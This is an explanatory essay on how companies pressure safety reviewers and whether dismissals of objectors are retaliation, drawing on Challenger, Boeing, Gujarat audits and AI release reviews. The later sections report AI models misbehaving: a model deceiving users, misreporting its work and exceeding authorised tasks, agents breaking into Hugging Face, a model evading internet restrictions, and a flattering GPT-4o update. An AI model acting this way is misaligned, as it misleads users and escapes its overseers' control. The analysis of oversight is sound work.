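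Random assignment is less effective inside a company than it was in Gujarat, where it kept factories from replacing strict auditors with lenient ones. At an AI company, a product manager might lose the power to choose the reviewer, but the chief executive could still dismiss anyone in the pool.

We don't know which of the four changes had the largest effect in Gujarat. Every factory under the new system got the whole package, except for the bonus, which came a year later, and the researchers thought 473 factories were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If factories can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and occasional back-checks may not outweigh that benefit. An auditor whose work nobody checks can keep the higher fee and go on inventing numbers, or take a bribe as well.

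Two findings suggest that the accuracy bonus and the back-checks each helped. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the factories under the new system just when the bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check at a factory under the old system became more accurate at such factories. But the researchers hadn't randomised either, so another cause is possible. A company that adopted only the cheapest part of the package couldn't count on a proportionate benefit. The scheme also ran for just two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the back-checks might eventually have begun colluding with the auditors.

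### The night before the Challenger launch

The engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, were in a position closer to an AI reviewer's. They had to say whether their own employer's product was safe to use while NASA, an important customer, wanted to launch.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night at the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA officials sharply challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk among themselves.

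During the break, Jerald Mason, a senior executive, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch. The engineers who had argued against it had no vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation, so one of the four managers signed it. The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, and all seven people on board died.

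The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at NASA's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. McDonald later said that Thiokol had demoted him for telling the commission about that evening. After members of Congress took up his case, the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

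The engineers couldn't prove their case that night. They had also seen seal damage after a warm launch, and they looked mainly at the flights with damage. The commission later added the flights without damage, which made the pattern much clearer. Seals had heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

So the managers only had to treat inconclusive evidence of danger as a reason to go ahead. They didn't have to falsify anything or reject a conclusive test. Thiokol's engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but several felt that this time they had to show it was unsafe. An AI reviewer with a few worrying results and a launch the next day could easily end up in the same position.

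The case shows that a negative recommendation can be reversed within an evening without anyone threatening the people who made it. We can't infer from one disaster how often managers overrule engineers, or how often the engineers turn out to be right, because nobody holds an inquiry into a launch that succeeds despite an objection.

### Boeing's certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some Boeing employees to do part of its aircraft certification work. They represent the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the agency's rules, but Boeing pays them.

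Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and drew attention to this arrangement. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the aircraft included results from Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Neither figure is a rate of retaliation. "Potential undue pressure" could cover anything from a threat to an impatient email, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. Still, a substantial minority were uneasy about reporting such pressure, even though resisting it was part of their formal role.

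Congress ordered an independent review in 2020 (Koenig, 2024), and the FAA published the expert panel's report in February 2024. It draws on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Staff who did certification work questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would ensure open communication and protect people from retaliation. According to 6abc's *FAA finds aircraft maker's culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation*, the panel also linked managers' conflicts of interest to the hesitation to report concerns. Rosenblatt, in *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*, adds that employees lacked confidence that their suggestions would change anything, so fear and a sense of futility occurred together here, as they did in the whistleblower cases.

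By then Boeing had reorganised the management of the certification unit to make its members more independent. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) relays the panel's view that this had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation. A manager could still punish someone through salary decisions or the ranking that determines whom the company furloughs (sends home without pay) when work is short.

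Boeing had changed the reporting lines and told people that the certification staff were independent, and the panel gave it credit for both. But someone who blocked a design could still drop a few places in a ranking months later, a risk that also matters when designing a release review.

The panel found opportunities for retaliation and people who feared it, but didn't establish how many people had suffered it. Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up but had more work to do. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and is tracking their completion, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

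### How often objectors suffer retaliation

Beri and Baker found retaliation against 57–67% of their 30 whistleblowers, but the way they chose the cases makes it very unlikely that this rate applies to every employee who disagrees with a launch.

The researchers drew cases at random from two lists, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers, and one from Wikipedia, and used only cases from 1970 onwards. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, reading interviews and news reports and recording 58 items of information. They give ranges because they counted a case as unclear when they couldn't tell whether something had happened. Retaliation definitely occurred in 17 cases and possibly in three more.

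In retaliation, 27–37% of the whistleblowers were harassed, 20–30% unjustly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats.

The random draw makes the sample representative of the lists, though with 17 cases out of 30, the true rate on the lists could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. But the lists don't represent everyone who objects to something at work. Beri and Baker point out that the lists include only people whose reports succeeded, and that they favour famous cases. A reviewer whose manager accepts an objection and delays the launch wouldn't appear on Wikipedia.

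An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 employees raise objections and 100 of them suffer retaliation, a rate of 10%. Retaliation makes a better news story, so suppose that one in ten of those 100 becomes well known, but only one in 100 of the other 900. A list of well-known objectors would then contain ten people who suffered retaliation and nine who didn't. Anyone who studied the list would find a rate of 53%, more than five times the true one.

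Known cases could also understate how common retaliation is. Some people who suffer it never come to light, perhaps because they accept a settlement and agree to keep quiet, or because they never realise why their careers stalled. To measure the real rate, someone would have to track what happened to everyone who made a negative recommendation at a company, including those whose recommendations its leaders accepted. Nobody has published such a count for an AI company.

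The cases are better evidence of what can happen to an objector than of how often it happens. One closely resembles a release review. David Lochridge worked for OceanGate, which built the Titan submersible, and in 2018 he wrote an inspection report listing safety problems with the vessel. OceanGate dismissed him. He said the company had punished him for raising concerns, and the company sued him, accusing him of revealing confidential information. They eventually settled. Titan imploded in 2023, killing the five people aboard.

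### What carries over to AI companies

Reviewers at AI companies face almost the same risk of being penalized through pay, since these companies also decide on raises, bonuses and new grants of shares. The experiments on impartiality probably apply here too, since they concern ordinary habits of thought rather than anything specific to accounting. An AI company has one advantage over the regulator in Gujarat. Factories change from week to week, but an outside tester can run the same test on exactly the same model if the company gives her access.

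The standards that the other reviewers worked to are harder to carry over to AI. Gujarat limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a back-check could prove an auditor wrong. Boeing's certification staff compared designs with the FAA's published rules. AI reviewers often have no agreed figure for how many attacks a safeguard must withstand or how much help with a weapon is too much. Moore and colleagues deliberately gave their professional auditors problems that the accounting rules didn't settle. AI reviewers routinely face problems like that, which makes any bias harder to prove. Companies can reduce the difficulty by setting thresholds before they see the results, but they may not know where to set them for new kinds of risk.

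AI reviewers also tend to lack legal authority. When Boeing's certification staff withhold a finding, they act on behalf of an agency that can refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI advises leaders who can release the model over the reviewer's objections. This difference probably affects both the kind and the amount of pressure reviewers face. Boeing has a reason to pressure staff whose approval it needs. An AI executive who only has to hear a reviewer's advice may find it simpler to ignore it, and so have less reason to punish the reviewer. NASA and the US nuclear regulator now have formal procedures for staff who dissent, but these also work best when someone with authority has to respond.

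A company can supply part of that authority itself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, recommends an arrangement that most listed companies already use. The teams that build and sell a product manage its risks, specialists advise and challenge them, and a separate audit team checks whether the whole system works. The audit team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. Release reviewers mostly belong among the specialists, so an audit team wouldn't replace them. But it could track what happened to their recommendations and tell the board if warnings had become milder as they passed up through management.

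Schuett cites research that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. That research comes from other industries, however, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. He also warns that senior managers can capture an audit team, so that it stops challenging them. A head auditor has much the same conflict of interest as the reviewers whose treatment she is supposed to check if the chief executive decides her bonus and can choose her successor.

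## Recognising pressure in an AI release review

Pressure on a release review is anything leaders do to its timing, tests or criteria that makes approval more likely regardless of what the model is like. Leaders can apply it without threatening anyone, and sometimes without noticing. A reader who has the dates, test plans and earlier drafts can often tell whether the company gave the reviewer a fair chance to find a problem, even though nobody can tell from the finished review whether she was afraid.

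| Sign of pressure | What to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders fix the launch date before the results are in | Whether the plan allows for a failed test, and whether earlier dates have moved | Every company plans launches ahead |
| Testers get less time than they asked for | Which tests they cut, and who agreed to it | The model barely differs from one they have already tested |
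| Someone changes the criteria after a bad result | Dated versions of the criteria | The original test was faulty |
| Usage figures outweigh testers' warnings | Whether those figures could have picked up the harm the testers described | The warnings were a matter of taste |
| The review comes after the decision | Dates of the report, the approval and the launch invitations | Reviewers gave their findings in person and wrote them up later |

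A single sign of pressure is weak evidence, because the innocent explanation is often true. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but less so than they may seem, because they can share a cause. For example, a fixed launch date can lead to both short tests and a late report.

Cutting tests short does the most damage when the failure is rare. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in 1,000, testers who try 3,000 conversations have a 95% chance of seeing it. If they only have time for 500, the chance falls to 39%, and they will probably report, truthfully, that they found nothing.

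A change of criteria is more suspicious if it lets a failed model pass. Reviewers can check the change by running the new test on older models. If the old test was faulty, some of their results should change too, and not always in the company's favour.

### GPT-4o and the one-week test

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. That July, the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new procedure for detecting catastrophic risks, to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with the events, one of whom said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

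A representative of the Preparedness team told the paper that the testers had completed their work in a single week, which was tight but long enough. The team was rethinking its approach. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

Both sides agreed that the schedule was tight but disagreed about whether the safety work had suffered. Their accounts may be compatible, because testers can run every test on their list in a week and still have no time to investigate an odd result. Neither side described a reviewer recommending against the launch, so the accounts are evidence of pressure on the review but not of an override.

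The Wall Street Journal added in September 2024 that the safety staff had nine days to test the model and worked 20-hour days. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's minds. But OpenAI's summary of the test results, published in August, rated persuasion as borderline "medium", and its safety framework at the time allowed the release of medium-risk models. So the published rating doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rules.

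OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework's tracked risks in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through other policies. There is no evidence that GPT-4o's result prompted the change, which came 11 months after the model's launch, although it could look like a change of criteria after a bad result.

In an amended complaint published by Tech Justice Law (2025), a user named Allan Brooks has since alleged more broadly that Altman personally put "a rushed market release" ahead of the safety of vulnerable users. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it doesn't show what any reviewer advised.

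### Testers' unease and the April 2025 update

OpenAI's own account is the best source on how the company weighed a warning about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said the update had looked good in automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. But some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

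OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether these subjective remarks alone were reason enough to hold back the update. It chose to launch, citing the positive response from users, and later described that decision as wrong. It didn't name the person who made it.

The update had reached users by 25 April, and it flattered them. OpenAI said the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

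The A/B tests couldn't have settled the testers' worry, because people often enjoy flattery and may give better ratings to a model that flatters too much. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the update badly affected one user in 10,000. A test on 100,000 people would include about ten of them, too few to move the average. Among the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, there would be 50,000. OpenAI also had no launch test for flattery, so the testers had no figures to counter the favourable results.

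OpenAI was admitting a mistake, so it is believable that the testers raised a concern and the company set it aside. Its account is less reliable on how clear the concern was, because ignoring a vague warning is easier to excuse. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged flattery. But The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users. According to three employees, the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault before the launch.

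Neither account suggests that anyone pressured the testers. They said what they thought, and whoever made the decision trusted the usage figures more than their judgement. Protecting dissenters from retaliation wouldn't have helped. OpenAI's remedy addressed the problem more directly, by promising to treat concerns about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

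### The pause and restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and slowed the release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training in which a model gets rewards for good results) and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and adds roughly 20% to the computing required.

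OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, then began releasing it to a limited set of organisations on 3 September before opening it to ordinary subscribers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

In this case, OpenAI changed the schedule because of a worrying result, which is the opposite of what the Washington Post's sources described in 2024. But OpenAI hasn't published what its reviewers recommended. They may have asked for this restricted release, or wanted no release and got a compromise. Altman explained the pause in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". His post gives a reason for the decision but doesn't show whether anyone had to argue for it.

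The leaders may also have paused to keep staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and argued that more researchers would have left without it. Several senior safety people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, though Axios doesn't give their reasons. If Freedman is right, the company needed its reviewers to stay, which gave them some influence that doesn't appear in any safety framework.

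OpenAI's decision to rewrite its safety framework at that moment looks like changing the criteria after a bad result. The company's explanation is plausible, since most of the text dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Readers can check it by comparing the two versions once the new one appears. If the new version would let a model like Astra through with weaker safeguards than the April 2025 rule for Critical models requires, OpenAI will need to justify that change separately.

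### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had cancelled the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relayed its account of the internal tests. In those tests, the model deceived users more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking them.

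OpenAI had a reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "model laziness", its tendency to give up on hard tasks. But Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6.

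An unfavourable review stopped a planned launch, though these reports don't settle who made the decision or whether a senior leader had opposed it. The test results must have reached someone with the power to cancel the launch, and that person did so on the same day that Anthropic launched a competing model. The case counts against the view that OpenAI always puts the launch first.

It is harder to say what would have happened in a quieter year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. On 20 September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models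 without outside safety checks. Even a chief executive who cared only about the share price would have been reckless to launch a model known to exceed its authorisation.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose that a company that takes its reviewers seriously would shelve a model like this 90% of the time, while a company that ignores them would do so 10% of the time in an ordinary year. An observer who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either kind, and then saw it shelve the model, should become 90% confident that it takes its reviewers seriously. But under this much scrutiny, a company that ignores its reviewers might shelve the model 70% of the time. The observer's confidence should then rise only from 50% to 56%.

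The faults were also bad for business, because customers don't want an assistant that lies about its work. A product manager might have rejected the model too, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The April 2025 update was a harder test of the company's priorities because the testers were criticising something users liked.

The pauses still had drawbacks for OpenAI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says halting training hurt its competitive position and that it couldn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. It would be more informative if OpenAI shelved a popular model for a fault its users wouldn't notice, at a time when nobody outside the company was watching.

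### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

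The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but hasn't yet had to prove them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims, and that the 80 cases are OpenAI's own count of loss-of-control incidents rather than 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes that OpenAI worked constructively with the office, accusing it of answering subpoenas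 with little more than blog posts and redacted messages.

The complaint is only indirect evidence about release reviews, because its central allegations concern how OpenAI tested and trained its models. The state contrasts the safeguards that OpenAI tries to build into its public models with the ones it leaves out during experiments. A company could be careless in the laboratory and strict about releases, but if its leaders did put speed first in the laboratory, it would be surprising if they never did so when deciding on releases.

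California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. If managers saw the signs and carried on to save time, that is evidence of pressure, but if nobody saw them, the monitoring was poor. Constantin's report partly supports the second explanation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. But a company in a hurry may also be quicker to assume that a model is harmless, and only internal messages from those weeks could show whether that happened.

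Other accusations are more relevant to reviewers. In a suit filed in June 2026, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* claims that California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns, but Pravda.ru is a weak source, and the Associated Press report doesn't mention any such allegation. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that three former employees say OpenAI fired them for speaking out about safety, and that the company denies this.

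### Pressure, personal interest or honest disagreement

Pressure on a review and a reviewer's conflict of interest can both lead to a lenient report, but replacing the reviewer fixes only the conflict of interest. An outsider who owned no OpenAI shares would still have had about a week to test GPT-4o in May 2024. A reviewer with six months, every test she asked for and $5 million in shares is under no schedule pressure, but the shares may still bias her towards judging the model safe. The public accounts of these releases describe schedules, test results and decisions, but not what any individual reviewer owned or stood to lose, so we can't use them to show that a personal stake changed anyone's advice.

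People can honestly disagree even without time pressure or a stake in the outcome. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two companies had different models and safeguards, so both could have been right. Disagreeing with a cautious colleague also doesn't show that someone has given in to commercial pressure, because cautious testers are sometimes wrong.

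Suppose a reviewer finds that attackers got past a model's safeguards in three out of 100 attempts, and she recommends a delay. Her manager, who wants to launch, might argue that the three attacks needed rare expertise and extracted only answers that were already in textbooks. She can check both claims, and a second expert who doesn't know the launch date can judge them. If the expert agrees with the manager, the manager's argument was probably honest, even if he also wanted a bonus for launching.

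If a manager says only that the launch is on Thursday, he has given no reason to think the model is safer than the reviewer reported. It is harder to judge a manager who a month earlier accepted a limit of one success in 100, then makes the textbook argument on Wednesday night. His argument may still be correct, and a second expert should consider it on its merits. But the company should record that he raised it only after the model had failed, and give the reviewer time to answer it.

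## Judging whether a dismissal was retaliation

Suppose a company dismisses a reviewer a month after she recommended against a release. Showing that this was retaliation means showing that she would probably have kept her job if she had stayed quiet. It isn't enough that her concern was a good one, or that the company treated her badly. She could have been right about the model and still have been dismissed for sending confidential files to a friend. The company could also have dismissed her because it got its facts wrong, and not because of her recommendation.

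Real misconduct doesn't rule out retaliation either. If managers ignore a rule for years and then enforce it against the one person who held up a launch, the stated reason is true and still a pretext. Managers rarely write down that they are punishing someone for an objection, so an investigator usually has to work from the circumstances. (Courts do the same, under burdens of proof that differ from law to law.)

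### What an investigator asks

The investigator starts with what the employee said and to whom. A dated recommendation against a release is easy to use as evidence. If the employee has criticised the company in many meetings, the case is harder because there may be no single concern to connect to the dismissal.

Next, the investigator checks whether the person who decided on the dismissal knew about the reviewer's concern. If he didn't, he can't have been punishing her for it, but someone else may have been. A product manager who resents a delay could report the reviewer for a minor breach of the rules, and a personnel officer who has never heard of the delay could then dismiss her in good faith. The investigator therefore also has to find out who started the inquiry into the reviewer's conduct.

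A dismissal soon after a concern is stronger evidence of retaliation when the employee rarely raises concerns. If a reviewer objects once in two years and an unrelated dismissal is equally likely to come in any month, there is only about a 4% chance that it comes in the month after her objection. But if her colleague raises a concern every month, any dismissal will closely follow one of them, and most people who work on AI safety are more like the colleague.

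The investigator also asks whether the company treated other employees the same way for the same conduct. This comparison can mislead if she looks only at those the company caught. Suppose 60 employees break the rules by messaging outsiders on their own phones. The company checks the phones of six outspoken critics and dismisses all six. It treated everyone it checked the same way, but it chose whom to check unfairly.

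A change in the company's stated reason for a dismissal is suspicious, particularly if the company gives a new reason after the employee disproves the old one. But a company that first says "she mishandled information" and later says "she sent test results to a former colleague" may only be adding detail, since lawyers often advise companies to say little at first.

Finally, the investigator looks at who carried out the company's own inquiry, and whether the employee could answer the allegations before the company decided to dismiss her. If the person who ran the inquiry reports to the executive whose launch she opposed, that person has a conflict of interest. Their conclusion may still be right, but other people have less reason to accept it.

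### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI's "adult mode"

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team, in early January after a leave of absence. OpenAI said the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. Beiermeister told the newspaper that the allegation was "absolutely false".

Before her dismissal, she had opposed "adult mode", a planned ChatGPT feature that would let adults have sexual conversations with the model. According to the newspaper's sources, she had told colleagues that the feature could harm users, that OpenAI's measures against child-exploitation material weren't effective enough, and that the company couldn't reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI said that her departure wasn't related to any issue she had raised while working there.

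Beiermeister's team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products, so she wasn't one of the staff who test models for catastrophic risks. But she was judging whether a new feature's safeguards were good enough for launch, which is close to a reviewer's work. Her objection is closer to a negative recommendation than most of the concerns raised in these cases.

The timing fits retaliation, since OpenAI was planning to launch the feature within months, but it also fits a colleague's complaint that happened to arrive while she was arguing against adult mode. The date of the complaint would help a great deal in deciding between these explanations. If the colleague complained before she objected to the feature, her objection can't have prompted the complaint, though it could still have affected how severely the company responded. If he complained afterwards, an investigator would want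 to know whether anyone had encouraged him.

Neither account is proved, because there is no public record of who investigated the complaint, what they found, whether the executives behind adult mode took part in the decision, or how OpenAI had handled similar complaints.

The case also shows why a company can't simply promise never to dismiss someone who has raised a safety concern. The male colleague was also entitled to a fair hearing. If his complaint was well-founded, it would have been unfair to him for OpenAI to drop it because the person he accused was a prominent critic of a launch.

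### Devin Kim's complaint against xAI

In a June 2026 complaint, Devin Kim alleged that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to give a presentation on safety. A complaint contains one side's claims, so it can't by itself establish why xAI dismissed him.

Kim's allegation differs a little from the usual one because a dismissal just before a presentation could stop people from hearing a concern as well as punish someone for having it. The short interval matters only if the person who dismissed him knew about the presentation and had some idea of what he would say. Calendar entries, slide drafts and messages about them could show whether this was so.

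The date xAI began preparing the dismissal is at least as important. If managers were already drafting the paperwork when Kim scheduled his talk, the talk probably didn't cause the dismissal. If the talk had been on the calendar for weeks and managers decided to dismiss him after seeing his slides, his account becomes much more likely. Like the date, any reason xAI gives should be checked against documents from before the dismissal rather than explanations from after it.

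The nine months between the dismissal and the complaint are weak evidence either way, because people often need that long to find a lawyer, collect evidence and decide whether to risk their next job. A planned presentation on safety also doesn't show that Kim reviewed releases, since an engineer or researcher could give one without a formal say in whether a model launched.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026

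OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. This case has more public evidence than the other recent ones because the three published their side and OpenAI replied several times.

All three wanted AI companies to make sure people could still read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They feared that new designs would let models reason less visibly. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and within weeks the company opened a leak investigation.

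Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's account, reports that OpenAI's security team then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named a suspected leaker, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research nonprofit. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

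| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher recalls being given | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor a model's reasoning; technical contact for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack | He had dealt with an outside group through unapproved channels | Talking to that group was his job |
| Balesni | Tested models for behaviour their developers didn't intend; worked on an agreement between companies to keep reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, and removed sensitive details first |
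| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked IT to end her access, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Release reviews rely on evidence like Balesni's tests and Wang's safety cases, so both did work close to a reviewer's. Korbak was mainly a researcher. No public account describes any of the three recommending against a particular release. Their known disagreements with the company were about model designs, the pace of development and how much outsiders could see.

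Senior people at OpenAI knew about some of this. In a Slack channel that included Pachocki, Balesni had posted a proposal by Greenblatt asking companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni also wrote a similar proposal with colleagues, and said he later discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak said he had warned colleagues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wouldn't get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. But OpenAI hasn't said who decided on the dismissals, so we don't know whether the three had argued with that person.

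The timing of the dismissals doesn't help much in judging whether they were retaliation. They came about a month after both the suspected leak and METR's report on the attack, which embarrassed OpenAI. We would expect dismissals around then from either retaliation or a genuine leak inquiry.

It is more useful to ask how OpenAI treated other critics. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the summer's petition to slow down AI development. The company evidently didn't dismiss most of them, so signing can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. But the three were more prominent than most signatories and worked more closely with outsiders. The best comparison would be with the other employees whom the security team questioned. If some of them had also used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their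 jobs, OpenAI would have to explain the difference.

### Did OpenAI's reason stay the same?

OpenAI's general explanation has been consistent. In its first statement, quoted by the blogger thezvi, the company accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company repeated that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said it had reached that conclusion after a thorough investigation. It has denied throughout dismissing them for raising safety concerns.

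ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI's statement that day gave no more specific reason. OpenAI told Huo that each of the three researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* adds that the company referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without describing it. These statements are consistent, but each widens the accusation without giving the researchers anything specific to answer.

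Wang's case is the most puzzling. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but an OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company didn't have a problem with the access itself. The company may have meant that she was allowed access but misused it. Wang denies sharing what she read. If OpenAI has evidence of misuse, it could clear up the apparent contradiction by telling her what the evidence is.

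The disappearing messages are ambiguous too, because they would be useful both to someone leaking secrets and to someone trying to protect them. OpenAI said it hadn't approved this use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. Once the messages are gone, neither side can use them to prove its case. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

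Balesni says that in his exit call, OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets. If OpenAI objected to what he disclosed, the dismissal was about confidentiality, but if it objected to how much he talked to safety groups even when he disclosed nothing secret, the dismissal came close to punishing the safety work itself. His recollection doesn't settle which OpenAI meant, though a written reason might have.

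OpenAI's inquiry also has weaknesses that don't depend on whose account is true. The company's own security team carried it out, and Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing. Korbak and colleagues mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI raised with them. If the rumour influenced the decision, the company dismissed them without hearing their answer to it. A decision made this way is more likely to be wrong, though this one could still have been correct.

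Even Balesni wrote that part of him hoped the dismissals had resulted from a badly run investigation by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer. In that case, they would be unjust but not retaliatory. The public evidence shows that OpenAI didn't explain itself well to the researchers or anyone else. It doesn't show whether the three broke the rules, or whether the company would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct.

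### What has happened since

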